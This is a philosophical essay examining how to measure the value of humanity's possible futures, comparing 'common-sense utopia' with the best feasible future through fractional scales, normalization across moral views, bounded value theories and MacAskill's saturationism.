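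Comparing a future with extinction or the neutral level can show only that it is good. To call it very good, we need to say how far above that baseline it is, and in what units. Moorhouse's remark suggests using all the good that people have achieved so far as the unit. Common-sense utopia has over ten times as many people alive at once as the world does now, all of them wonderfully happy. If it lasts, it could easily be better than extinction by more than that unit. This claim needs no threshold of excellence, but it does depend on the choice of unit. Users of the fractional measure make similar choices when they put the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile or set the threshold for a mostly great future at 50%.

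### Aladdin's lamp

People who agree on every comparison can still disagree about how to feel. Draper (1999), in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, takes up this question for individual lives. He begins with a formula from the philosopher Fred Feldman, which values an event for a person by taking the value of their life if it happens and subtracting the value of their life if it doesn't. Feldman imagines dying in a plane crash on the way to Europe. His life would be worth 500 if he died and 1,100 if he survived:

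500 − 1,100 = −600

Feldman concludes that his death would be a terrible misfortune. Draper accepts the subtraction but denies that the conclusion follows. He notes that he failed to find Aladdin's lamp that day, and so missed out on three wishes from an omnipotent genie. By the formula, this was enormously bad for him, but it would be silly to be upset about it.

Draper therefore distinguishes what is comparatively bad from what he calls a genuine evil, which merits a feeling such as dread, sadness or disappointment. In a footnote, he warns that when we value things by comparing them with their alternatives, we separate value from the emotions that usually go with it. We then have to say that some things are enormously good or bad for us but give us no reason for delight or distress. He thinks this is harmless if we know we are doing it; Moorhouse's "missing mood" results from forgetting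 that we are.

Some missed benefits do merit distress, and in many of Draper's examples, whether they do depends on how likely the benefit was. If unexpected jury duty stops him from taking a long-awaited trip to Barcelona with his closest friends, he has suffered a misfortune. If someone offers a million dollars to the first person to climb Everest barefoot, nobody suffers a misfortune by failing to win it. Losing a state lottery merits only the mildest disappointment, but dropping the winning ticket down a storm drain merits much more. Draper is also somewhat inclined to say that a sweepstakes finalist with a one-in-three chance of winning a million dollars suffers a misfortune by losing.

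Draper proposes a principle to cover the clearest cases. Suppose someone is highly likely to receive a large benefit, knows this and hopes to receive it, but an event prevents this and leaves them with a much less valuable life than they would have had. Other things being equal, the event is a misfortune and severe disappointment is a fitting response. Draper doesn't claim that these conditions are necessary. By "likely" he means objective chance, so feeling sure of success doesn't make a barefoot climber's failure a misfortune.

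Missing a better future seems worse the more likely humanity was to reach it. The best feasible future isn't impossible to reach, but with odds of one in ten thousand, missing it seems most like losing the lottery. Humanity might have had a much better chance of a future that was still far better than common-sense utopia. If it had a one-in-three chance of a future a thousand times as good as that utopia, missing it would be a greater loss. If humanity already had ships on their way to other galaxies and lost them all to a freak accident, that would be worse still, like losing a winning lottery ticket.

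Draper says that if deserts were littered with lamps containing obliging genies, it would be a misfortune not to find one. Similarly, if most civilisations like ours went on to settle the galaxies and fill them with wonderful lives, it would be unlucky to end up around one star. How disappointed we should be depends on how likely humanity was to avoid the shortfall, as well as on its size.

Draper adds that people who have done well usually have less reason for disappointment. A healthy eighty-year-old who learns that she will die soon may reasonably have hoped for several more good years, but she should be less disappointed if she considers how many people never reach eighty. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia have likewise done extremely well in happiness, freedom and peace. Nagel's contented man with a brain injury lacks this consolation, because his life isn't going well by human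 standards.

Draper also distinguishes benefits people can flourish without, such as a magic lamp, from indispensable ones, such as enjoyment. He is inclined to think it would be reasonable to be troubled if everyone lost the ability to enjoy anything for the last six months of life, even though nobody could prevent it. Common-sense utopia doesn't seem to lack anything indispensable.

But Draper finds it hard to say how well a person must fare to fare well *enough*. Someone in suspended animation for a million years gets nothing out of life during that time, but has no cause for complaint if their total prospects are unaffected. He also takes seriously the idea that our standards for a good human life depend on the natural limits of such lives. If standards for civilisations work the same way, a civilisation that can reach billions of galaxies may have to do much more to count as excellent.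 A threshold of excellence would then start to look like a fractional measure.

None of this gives people today a reason to aim lower. Draper says that failing to find the lamp is well worth avoiding, even if it may be impossible to avoid. Moorhouse and MacAskill can agree that the inhabitants of common-sense utopia would have nothing to grieve over and still think that we should try for something much better. But if Draper is right, a very large gap in value isn't enough to justify a phrase like "tragically mediocre".

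### Does "very good" invite complacency?

Calling common-sense utopia very good doesn't mean that nothing could be better, though people who call it that may stop trying to improve on it. On an absolute measure, using the made-up numbers, the future worth 100 million is still better than the one worth 1,000, by 99,999,000. Someone could add that we need only aim for a good enough future, but that would be a rule about choice, and it doesn't follow from the absolute measure.

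One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* agrees with Moorhouse and MacAskill that near-best futures are a narrow target, and expects humanity to miss it. They would rather make society better at moving towards good outcomes in general, and they hope to reach a future that is "plausibly very good in absolute terms". This is still ambitious, since they want to reshape institutions, technologies and even our moral psychology to get there.

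The charge of complacency is fairer when people call a future "very good" without saying how valuable it is. Common-sense utopia and a future a hundred thousand times as valuable might both be "very good", but someone choosing between them needs to know how much better one is.

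## What the fraction depends on besides the future itself

As in the example of the astronomers, a future's score can fall even though nothing in it has changed. A future worth 10 units more than extinction scores 10% if the best feasible future is worth 100, but only one billionth if the reachable universe turns out to be much larger and the best feasible future is worth 10 billion.

The score can also rise without anyone's life getting better. If physicists found that nothing humanity could build would survive a journey between galaxies, the best feasible future would be far smaller, and on a linear view common-sense utopia would score much higher.

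This doesn't matter to someone who has a single moral view and knows how large the reachable universe is. Dividing every value by 10 billion instead of 100 doesn't change which options or gambles are better. But people can make mistakes when they average scores that are fractions of different amounts.

Suppose the universe is equally likely to be small or large. The best feasible future is worth 100 units if it is small and 10 billion if it is large. Humanity can stay local, which yields 50 units in a small universe and nothing in a large one. Or it can expand, which yields nothing in a small universe and a billion units in a large one.

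| Policy | Small universe | Large universe | Average score | Average units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay local | 50 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 25% | 25 |
| Expand | 0 (0%) | 1 billion (10%) | 5% | 500 million |

Staying local looks five times better than expanding if we average the scores, but on a linear view expanding is 20 million times better. Using the same best feasible future in both columns would prevent this mistake. But the probabilities that define the best feasible future belong to an observer who is much better informed than we are and would presumably know how big the universe is. We don't know that, so we don't know what to divide by. It's safer to average the values in units before dividing.

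The score also depends on some very small probabilities, because the best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile. Suppose that one possible technology would let humanity create 10 billion units of value, and that many futures without it are worth 100 units but none is worth more. If the chance of getting the technology and using it well is 1 in 5,000, the best feasible future is worth 10 billion, and our 10-unit future scores one billionth. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the best feasible future is worth only 100, and the same 10-unit future scores 10%, which is a hundred million times higher.

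The zero point of the scale is also slightly imprecise. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures with "near-term extinction" in their essay, but *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of it by MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username), places extinction "in a few hundred years". A few more centuries of human life hardly matter to a future that scores 0.5, but they could determine whether a future very close to zero scores above or below it.

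### Vast joy and vast suffering near zero

On a linear view, an ideal society that fills one galaxy scores 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A galaxy full of misery, as bad as the ideal society is good, scores −5 × 10⁻¹¹. Most people would think the difference between these two futures was larger than anything in history, but their scores differ by only 10⁻¹⁰. Rounded to three decimal places, both futures score 0.000, the same as extinction.

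The definition of Surviving counts values within 0.001 of zero as near zero, a range that is large in absolute terms. A thousandth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 million, so the range runs from 20 million galaxies of ideal flourishing to 20 million galaxies of equally intense misery.

We lose no information if we keep the minus sign and enough decimal places. But talking about "near-zero futures" as if they resembled one another is misleading. To know whether to hope for a future or dread it, we need the sign first, and then how much joy or suffering it contains.

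Large amounts of good and bad can also cancel out, so you can't tell from the fraction how much bad a future contains. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future with a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of bad things and one common-sense utopia around a single star. If good and bad weigh equally, the galaxies cancel, leaving only the value of the small utopia. On a linear view, the future then scores barely above zero. On a view that subtracts the bad from the good and then applies a low ceiling, it scores the same as common-sense utopia alone, which might be 0.8.

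An absolute total would hide them just as well, because it also subtracts the bad from the good. Reporting the two separately avoids this.

### One future on three moral views

The score would depend on the moral view even if everyone agreed about what a future contained and what else was feasible. In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three kinds of utilitarianism: one with no limit on how good or bad things can get, one that limits both, and one that limits only how good they can get.

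| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Someone who is unsure which view is right might give each one a third of their credence and take the average. For common-sense utopia, that gives

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53

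This seemingly reasonable compromise assumes that the step from extinction to the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, which nothing in the views supports. Each view determines only how its own gaps compare with one another, so we could multiply its whole column by ten and still describe the view equally well.

To see how much depends on this, suppose that the step matters *k* times as much on the unbounded view as on the other two. The combined score of common-sense utopia is then

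(0.0001*k* + 0.8 + 0.8) / (*k* + 2)

The result is 0.53 when *k* is 1, 0.13 when *k* is 10, and 0.016 when *k* is 100. The credences and everything in the three columns stay the same throughout.

### Why 0 and 1 shouldn't stay fixed across views

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the simple average because of what it would have implied around the 1920s, when cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unbounded view, that makes the best feasible future over a billion times better, so a given benefit becomes a much smaller fraction of it. On a view with a low ceiling, the best feasible future is about as good as before.

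Suppose someone splits her credence equally between an unbounded view and a low-ceiling view, and has to choose between options A and B. On the unbounded view, A is better by 10 units. On the low-ceiling view, B is better by 1% of the distance from extinction to the best feasible future. At first she believes that the best feasible future is worth 100 units on the unbounded view, so A's advantage counts as 0.1 and B's as 0.01, and she picks A. Then she learns that it's worth 10 billion units. A's advantage now counts as one billionth and B's still counts as 0.01, so she switches to B.

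She has learned that there are more galaxies, but nothing new about either option. Yet the view that gives galaxies the most weight is now almost irrelevant to her choice. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd. The same problem arises if we fix the distance from the worst feasible future to extinction, or from the worst to the best, since those distances also depend on how much of the universe is within reach.

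Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, raise a different objection to equalising the distance from worst to best. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range from worst to best, this lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. She should then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

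They prefer to equalise variance, a standard measure of how spread out a set of values is. The method has three steps:

1. List the options a person might face, with a probability for each.
2. For each moral theory, find the average value of the options and the average squared distance from it, which is the variance.
3. Stretch or shrink each theory's scale until the variances are equal.

Suppose two theories evaluate the same hundred equally likely options. A strict rule-based theory permits fifty, each worth 1, and forbids fifty, each worth 0. The second theory values ninety-eight options at 0.5, one at 1 and one at 0. Both theories have a range of 1, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.5 for the first and about 0.07 for the second. Equalising the variances makes the second theory's range about seven times as wide as the first's, because its extreme options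 are rare.

A linear view of the future is more like the theory with rare extremes, because most futures have values near zero and the best ones are far higher. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, giving each view the same variance therefore makes the distance from extinction to a near-best future larger on this unbounded view than on either bounded one.

The probabilities in step 1 are meant to be the person's most basic ones, from before she learned anything about the world. Discoveries in cosmology don't change them, so the theories keep their relative weights. But Moorhouse and MacAskill admit in a footnote that this has an awkward consequence. Someone who knew nothing about the world would have to allow for universes in which people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. Those universes account for most of what is at stake on an unbounded view. If we set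 the scale with them in mind, unbounded views should have very little influence on what we do here.

It is also unclear why we should equalise anything. If we find theories equally likely, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want them to have, in some sense, equal influence over what we do. They consider the objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if less is at stake on one theory than on another, we should just say so. The three of them disagree about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare.

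### Two options and three methods

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the methods on a choice between two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, the figures in their table give these expected values:

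| Moral view | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

With 0 and 1 fixed across views, the safety-focused option averages 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333, far worse than extinction. Almost all of that negative score comes from the 10% chance of dystopia on the view with no floor. If that were a 10% chance of extinction instead, the upside-focused option would score 0.7 on every view and win. So even with the scale fixed this way, the result doesn't really support preferring common-sense utopia to the best feasible future.

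Another method is to find choices on which two views agree. An unbounded utilitarian and someone who accepts only a ceiling make the same choice whenever only suffering is at stake, so it's natural to say that a given amount of suffering is equally bad on both views. The worst feasible future is −1 in the unbounded column and −10,000 in the ceiling-only column, so we multiply the unbounded column by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about every choice among good futures, so their columns can stay as they are.

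The safety-focused option now averages about 167, and the upside-focused option about 1,667. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise find that this method makes the upside-focused option look far better.

Common-sense utopia scores 1 on the rescaled unbounded view and 0.8 on the bounded ones. The closeness of these scores is partly a coincidence, since the numbers are made up, but it suggests a different way to describe the disagreement. In the original table, common-sense utopia looks nearly worthless on one view and excellent on the others. After rescaling, it is about equally good on all three views, and the views differ over how much better the best feasible future would be.

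Equalising variance puts the safety-focused option slightly ahead on Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions. But if we use the table's figures and treat its four outcomes as equally likely when calculating the variances, the upside-focused option wins by 0.46 to 0.35. The method still needs a starting set of probabilities, and reasonable people could choose different ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which method is right, but they think the most plausible ones imply that more is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future on the unbounded view than on a bounded one. If so, someone unsure about ethics should often choose more like a believer in the unbounded view, at least when every option is better than extinction.

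In a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that if the value of the future depends on very many things all going right, even a successful effort might only take us from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum. In worlds where things tend to go right, success could get us the whole optimum, so he thought those worlds mattered far more. MacAskill replied that this reasoning works if things go right because future people come to hold the best moral views, but not if the optimum is easy to reach only because the correct moral view has a low ceiling. He wrote that treating the distance from 0 to 100% as equal across moral views would be "a big mistake", and that it only seems natural as "an artifact of the notation we've used".

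He is right to give this warning, and he is one of the people who devised the scale. Getting all of a small optimum isn't always better than getting a little more of an enormous one. If the enormous optimum is worth more than about 1.1 billion times the small one, going from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of it adds more value than the whole of the small one.

Probably no method avoids these problems altogether. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord on the question, concedes that "in a certain sense, this work failed". It also reports an impossibility result. If a common scale never goes against a unanimous preference and never lets one view decide everything, then whether one option beats another will sometimes depend on what other options there are, even if nobody would choose them. So the fractional scale isn't the only one on which unused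 possibilities affect the result.

### Fortune and potential

The fraction is a good measure of how much of its potential a civilisation realised, even if it isn't a good measure of how much credit its people deserve. But to use it this way, we need to know what the potential was.

The same problem comes up for individual lives. McMahan uses "fortune" to mean how someone's wellbeing compares with a suitable standard, and most of the difficulty lies in finding that standard. The standards he considers have rough equivalents for civilisations.

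One option is to judge individuals by what is normal for their species. McMahan imagines scientists giving some chimpanzees the minds of ten-year-old children. The clever chimpanzees breed until they outnumber the ordinary ones. By this standard, the ordinary chimpanzees have become unfortunate, although nothing has happened to them. It would be just as odd if common-sense utopia became a failure because distant civilisations had started doing better.

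McMahan does allow some comparisons with others. He says someone in the poorest tenth of Americans may rightly feel unfortunate even if she is better off than 95% of people alive. Grau argues in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that since McMahan allows these comparisons, he should also accept species as a legitimate standard. McMahan himself thinks the comparisons depend on whom people identify with. He doubts that people in an isolated colony on another planet would think they had become unfortunate if everyone on Earth suddenly became much cleverer, because the colonists would compare themselves with one another.

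We could instead judge individuals by the highest capacities they have ever had. This explains McMahan's verdict on Bertrand Russell after his stroke. By this standard, a civilisation would fall short if it forgot how to build starships, but not if it had never built any. McMahan rejects this standard because his brain-damaged infant never had higher capacities to lose.

He eventually favours a standard that includes the capacities an individual had the potential to develop. This standard most resembles the fractional measure, but he admits that he can't say where potential stops. Even a healthy child needs care and education to develop normally. If eye transplants were routine, we would say that someone born blind because of defective eyes had the potential to see. We say much the same when a drug supplies a chemical that someone's brain lacks. But if growing or grafting new brain tissue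 also counts, a dog might have the potential to think like a person, and by this standard every dog would be unfortunate. Smolkin (2018), in *Overall Lifelong Fortune*, argues that a later version of McMahan's standard has many counterexamples, and that it fails for the same basic reason McMahan gives for rejecting the species standard.

Civilisations have the same problem. If humanity could reach distant galaxies only with machines designed by minds far better than ours, or only with help from friendly aliens, it's unclear whether those galaxies are part of *humanity's* potential. Using a percentile settles this, but a small change in the odds can then change the answer enormously, as the example of the unlikely technology showed.

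The fraction also depends on when we measure it. McMahan says that a healthy infant far below its potential isn't unfortunate, because it hasn't yet had the chance to develop. A young civilisation at 1% of its potential may be doing fine for the same reason, so the fraction makes most sense for a complete history.

The fraction also depends on the date at which we measure humanity's potential. Suppose humanity permanently destroys its ability to leave the solar system and then builds a common-sense utopia. It scores close to 1 relative to what it can still achieve but, on a linear view, close to 0 relative to what was feasible before. Russell's case suggests using the earlier date, because we don't think his stroke made him more successful by lowering what he could achieve. If we used the later date, humanity could raise its score by destroying its own options.

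### Most of a little or a little of a lot

A small civilisation that achieves 95% of a best feasible future worth 100 units creates 95 units of value. A large one that achieves only 1% of a best feasible future worth 10 billion units creates 100 million, over a million times as much.

The large civilisation's future is much better, even though the small one realised far more of its potential. McMahan's view allows both judgments. He thinks that not being gods doesn't make us unfortunate, but that it is still better to be a higher form of being. Likewise, a civilisation could be quite successful for what it is and still have a much less valuable future than one that wasted nearly all its opportunities.

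Fortune is misleading if we treat it as the thing to maximise. In *Of Mice and Men*, his discussion of equality and animals, Peter Vallentyne uses it for a narrower purpose. Most animals have far less wellbeing than most people, so equality would seem to demand that people give up a great deal for them. Vallentyne calls this the "Problematic Conclusion" and suggests equalising fortune instead, by measuring wellbeing relative to cognitive capacity. His proposal is about fairness between individuals, and it doesn't imply that a gain in fortune is always worth more than a larger gain in wellbeing.

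Suppose we could give either 5 more units to the small civilisation or 400 million more to the large one. The 5 units would raise the small civilisation's score from 95% to 100%, while the 400 million would raise the large one's from 1% to 5%. If we cared only about percentage points, we would choose the 5 units, because they add five points rather than four. It's hard to think of a moral reason for that choice.

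Someone who still thinks the small civilisation is more successful can test what they mean by asking which of the two they would rather have exist. If they would choose the large one, they meant by "more successful" that the small civilisation used its chances better, and someone who uses an absolute measure can agree. If they would choose the small one, they may think unused potential is bad in itself.

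To check whether unused potential itself makes a future worse, we should compare futures that differ only in how much the civilisation could have achieved. Suppose two futures have the same people living the same lives, with 95 units of flourishing each, but one civilisation could have reached 100 units and the other 10 billion. If there is no reason to prefer either future, unused potential doesn't make a future worse. If the one with more unused potential is worse, we can ask how much extra flourishing would make up for it. If the answer is 20 units, that future is worth 75 units, and we should subtract the 20 before dividing by the value of the best feasible future.

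## Whether a very good future is worth risking for the best one

People who agree that common-sense utopia would be wonderful can still disagree about whether to give it up for a chance at something better. Suppose it scores 0.0001 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A gamble with a 1% chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, then has an expected value of 0.01, a hundred times that of a guaranteed common-sense utopia. By that score, the gamble is much better, even though humanity would almost certainly die out.

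On a linear view, 0.0001 is very generous. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts roughly 10²² star systems within humanity's reach, so a society around one star would score no more than about 10⁻²². Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. On these figures, that gamble would be about 10¹⁷ times as valuable as a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

### Why Moorhouse and MacAskill overrule their intuition

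Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems bizarre. Given a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a 10% chance of a truly best-case future, with extinction in a few hundred years otherwise, their strong intuition is to choose the utopia. Forethought reports a similar intuition that no possible future is good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of reaching it.

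Someone who prefers common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of the best feasible future must score the utopia above 0.1, while preferring it to a 0.1% chance only requires a score above 0.001. Both thresholds are well below the 0.5 that a mostly-great future needs. A person could therefore have both intuitions and still think that common-sense utopia misses most of what humanity could achieve, although they couldn't hold a linear view.

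Moorhouse and MacAskill overrule the intuition mainly because they can't find a plausible general theory of value that supports it. They also mention evidence that people often neglect scale, but don't rely on it.

MacAskill discusses a more direct argument for the gamble in Forethought's draft on the Saturation View. Swapping a very good outcome that is certain for a 99.9% chance of one with ten times as much wellbeing looks like an improvement, and so does each further swap of the same kind. But after 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything at all is about 2 in 10²². Someone who prefers the original outcome must refuse one of the swaps, and it's hard to say why they should refuse that one and not the one before it.

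The reachable universe allows far fewer swaps. Getting from one star to 10²² takes only 22 tenfold increases, and taking a 0.1% risk for each still leaves a 98% chance of success. A person would have to accept much larger risks each time to end up with a gamble as bad as the ones above.

The left column of the table below gives the highest risk of extinction that someone thinks is worth running for a tenfold increase. The right column gives the score they must then give to a single utopia, assuming that every star would support lives exactly as good as those in common-sense utopia.

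| Highest acceptable risk for a tenfold increase | Score of one common-sense utopia |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 |
| 3% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 27% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 10⁻²² |

The bottom row is the linear view. To prefer the utopia to a 10% chance of the best feasible future, someone only has to refuse, on average, risks of about 10% or more. Many people would refuse a 10% risk of extinction taken so that ten times as many people could live equally well. Their answer is harder to dismiss as a failure to grasp astronomical numbers, because the choice involves a factor of only ten.

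### Putting a ceiling on value

One way to keep the intuition is to adopt a bounded view. Forethought gives a simple example, bounded total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = *f*(total wellbeing in *o*)

where *f* always rises as wellbeing rises but never passes some ceiling. The function tanh, which flattens out as it approaches 1, would do. If common-sense utopia has 1 unit of wellbeing, its value is tanh(1), or about 0.76. Nothing can be worth more than 1, so the sure utopia is better than any gamble with less than a 76% chance of success, however good the prize. But if common-sense utopia has only 0.001 units, its value is about 0.001, so a great deal depends on where we put the ceiling.

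Bounded views also help with the St Petersburg paradox. In that game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximises expected money should pay any price to play. If the value of the prize has a ceiling, the game is worth only a limited amount.

Even with a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, though, the view can be linear in practice if other civilisations have created far more value than we could add. Suppose alien civilisations have created as much value as 10³⁰ common-sense utopias, and that *f*(*x*) is *x*/(*x* + 1), with *x* measured in utopias. Adding 10²² more utopias then increases the total by almost exactly 10²² times as much as adding one, just as on a linear view. We would therefore have to know how many aliens there were to decide whether to keep common-sense utopia or risk it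 for something better. Forethought finds it absurd that the value of distant or ancient civilisations should affect what it is best to do today.

A ceiling on the difference humanity makes would avoid this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can favour a prospect that is plainly worse for the universe. Suppose aliens are equally likely to have created 1 unit of value or none.

| | No alien value (50%) | 1 unit of alien value (50%) |
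|---|---|---|
| Option A | Humanity adds 1, total 1 | Humanity adds 1, total 2 |
| Option B | Humanity adds 2.1, total 2.1 | Humanity adds 0.1, total 1.1 |

Suppose the rest of the universe has an even chance of containing 0 or 1 units of value. Under option A, humanity adds 1 unit either way, so the total is 1 or 2. Under option B, humanity adds 2.1 units if the rest contains 0 and 0.1 if it contains 1, so the total is 2.1 or 1.1. B seems clearly better. But suppose humanity's contribution can't count for more than 1, and that adding 1 unit counts for 0.8 and adding 0.1 counts for 0.1. Then humanity's contribution counts for 0.8 on average under A and at most 0.55 under B, so A is better on this view. A defender could reply that we should care especially about what humanity achieves, but that sounds more like a concern with our own record than with how good the world is.

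Bounded views also need a way to count bad things. Let *g* be the amount of good and *b* the amount of bad. We can cap the two separately, which gives *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*) if both have the same ceiling, or subtract first and then cap the result, which gives *f*(*g* − *b*). Moorhouse and MacAskill compare an outcome that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with an outcome that has 5 units of good and no bad. Using *x*/(*x* + 1) again:

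| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Capped separately | 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Subtracted, then capped | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

Capping goods and bads separately lets one star system's worth of misery spoil an otherwise near-perfect future. The same share of the world's wealth, one part in 10²², would be about four millionths of a cent, using Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure of $400 trillion. Subtracting bads from goods before capping lets one small utopia lift a future of evenly balanced joy and misery from about as good as extinction to mostly great.

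Both results are strange, but neither shows that the gamble is better than the sure utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill asked whether mostly-great futures are easy to reach. Someone can agree that such futures are rare and still prefer keeping common-sense utopia to gambling it. Capping good and bad separately may strengthen the case for keeping it, because a society around one star could contain much less misery than a civilisation that fills the universe.

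Very bad futures are a more serious problem. Forethought describes a "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the solar system's resources go to supporting huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain. Ten times as many such beings seems roughly ten times as bad, and adding more would always make things worse. So it's hard to believe that badness has a limit, even if goodness does.

But suppose goodness has an upper limit that common-sense utopia almost reaches, while badness has no limit. The worst feasible future would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. If the chance of that worst future is greater than about 1 in 10²², humanity's survival is bad in expectation. People might adopt this view to avoid gambling away common-sense utopia, but it implies that extinction is better than survival whenever that utopia isn't guaranteed.

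Adding a floor creates the opposite problem. Once there is enough suffering, a vast amount more makes almost no difference, and a small amount of happiness could outweigh the extra suffering.

A reader of Moorhouse and MacAskill's work proposed a different kind of bounded view on the Effective Altruism Forum, on which

value = average welfare × *h*(number of individuals)

Here *h* rises more and more slowly as the population grows, unless average welfare is negative, in which case value stays proportional to the number of individuals. If a million galaxies of joy and a million of misery cancel out, average welfare is zero. Adding one small utopia barely changes that average, so it barely changes the value of the future.

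MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump. He said it was a version of a view first proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, but that it shares other problems with bounded views. In his reply, the view is linear in practice unless it applies only to the difference humanity makes, and it makes the value of new lives depend on unrelated lives. It also probably implies that near-term extinction is very good in expectation, because bad futures get worse with size much faster than good ones get better.

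The proposal can also leave common-sense utopia with a very low score. Even if a hundred billion people is enough for *h* to level off, average welfare has no cap. If lives in the best feasible future are a thousand times better, common-sense utopia still scores about 0.001.

### A ceiling based on variety

MacAskill's own bounded theory, saturationism, starts from a different intuition. He compares a world of very good and very different lives with a world in which the same number of people all live copies of the best of those lives. The second world has more total wellbeing, but he finds it impoverished.

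In Forethought's draft, he imagines all possible types of experience laid out on a landscape, with similar types close together. Each happy experience lights up its own type and the types near it. The more light a place already has, the less another experience adds. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each type *s*, add up the wellbeing that experiences contribute there: *I*(*s*) = Σ *f*(*uᵢ*) *σ*(*tᵢ*, *s*). Here *uᵢ* is the wellbeing of an experience, *tᵢ* is its type, *f* turns wellbeing into light, and *σ* is the share of that light that reaches *s*.
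2. Turn this intensity into brightness: *L*(*s*) = *φ*(*I*(*s*)). The function *φ* flattens out as it approaches 1.
3. Add up brightness across the landscape, weighted by *C*(*s*), the most value that each type can contribute. Do the same for suffering and subtract it:

V = ∫ *C*(*s*) *L*⁺(*s*) d*μ*(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) *L*⁻(*s*) d*μ*(*s*)

*L*⁺ is the brightness from happy experiences, *L*⁻ is the equivalent for suffering, and *μ* measures how much of the landscape each region covers.

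MacAskill also gives a toy version with nine types in a three-by-three grid. Wellbeing spreads equally over an experience's own square and its neighbours, and a square with intensity *x* has brightness *x*/(*x* + 1). If 18 units of wellbeing come from the type in the middle of the top row, they spread over six squares, giving each an intensity of 3 and a brightness of 0.75, for a total brightness of 4.5. Another 18 units of the same type would raise the total to about 5.1. If the extra 18 units came from the middle of the bottom row, the total would be about 7.1, so they would add four times as much value as 18 more units of the original type.

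Since no square can be brighter than 1, value in the toy version can't exceed 9. The full theory has a ceiling too, Vₘₐₓ, so a guaranteed outcome B is better than any gamble with a chance *p* of something wonderful, and nothing otherwise, as long as

*p* < V(B) / Vₘₐₓ

This gives MacAskill a principled reason to refuse one of the tenfold swaps, because at some point the only way to get ten times as much wellbeing is to add more of what is already abundant, and that isn't worth the risk.

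However, humanity would reach that point long after common-sense utopia. MacAskill thinks getting close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, because each experience lights up so little of the landscape. In replies to critics of Forethought's draft, he says that a future of diverse and joyful lives could still achieve only a small fraction of what is possible if all those lives were human-inspired. If common-sense utopia reached a trillionth of the ceiling and the best feasible future came close to the ceiling, saturationism would imply that we should refuse gambles with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, but still take the 0.1% gamble. So saturationism rules out the most extreme gambles but gives little support to the intuition that Moorhouse and MacAskill started with.

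Critics have also attacked the theory itself. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, and that no theorist can work this out in advance. It also objects that MacAskill fits his theory to his own intuitions. He acknowledges this, describing parts of the theory as mathematical structures that "generate the axiology we want". Because he chose its structure partly to avoid conclusions he finds implausible, any support the theory gives to intuitions about gambles is weaker. But he has a separate reason for thinking that near-copies add less and less value, since most people wouldn't want to spend a very long life repeating its single best moment.

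The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies by analogy that a varied life can be better as a whole even if some moments in it could have been happier. People who think the boundaries between lives matter greatly won't find that analogy convincing. MacAskill considers suffering the strongest objection to his view. If suffering saturates as happiness does, adding more of it can make the world hardly any worse, and if it doesn't, tiny chances of enormous suffering can outweigh everything else in every decision.

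### Better, but wrong to choose

Another way to resist the gamble is to accept that it's more valuable but deny that anyone may take it. In their notes, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a ban on imposing such risks on other people and a ban on fanatical gambles, which stake everything on a very small chance of an enormous gain. They point out that a linear view of value is compatible with the ban on fanatical gambles. MacAskill likewise says he isn't arguing that we should always maximise the good whatever the means, or that we should abandon common sense.

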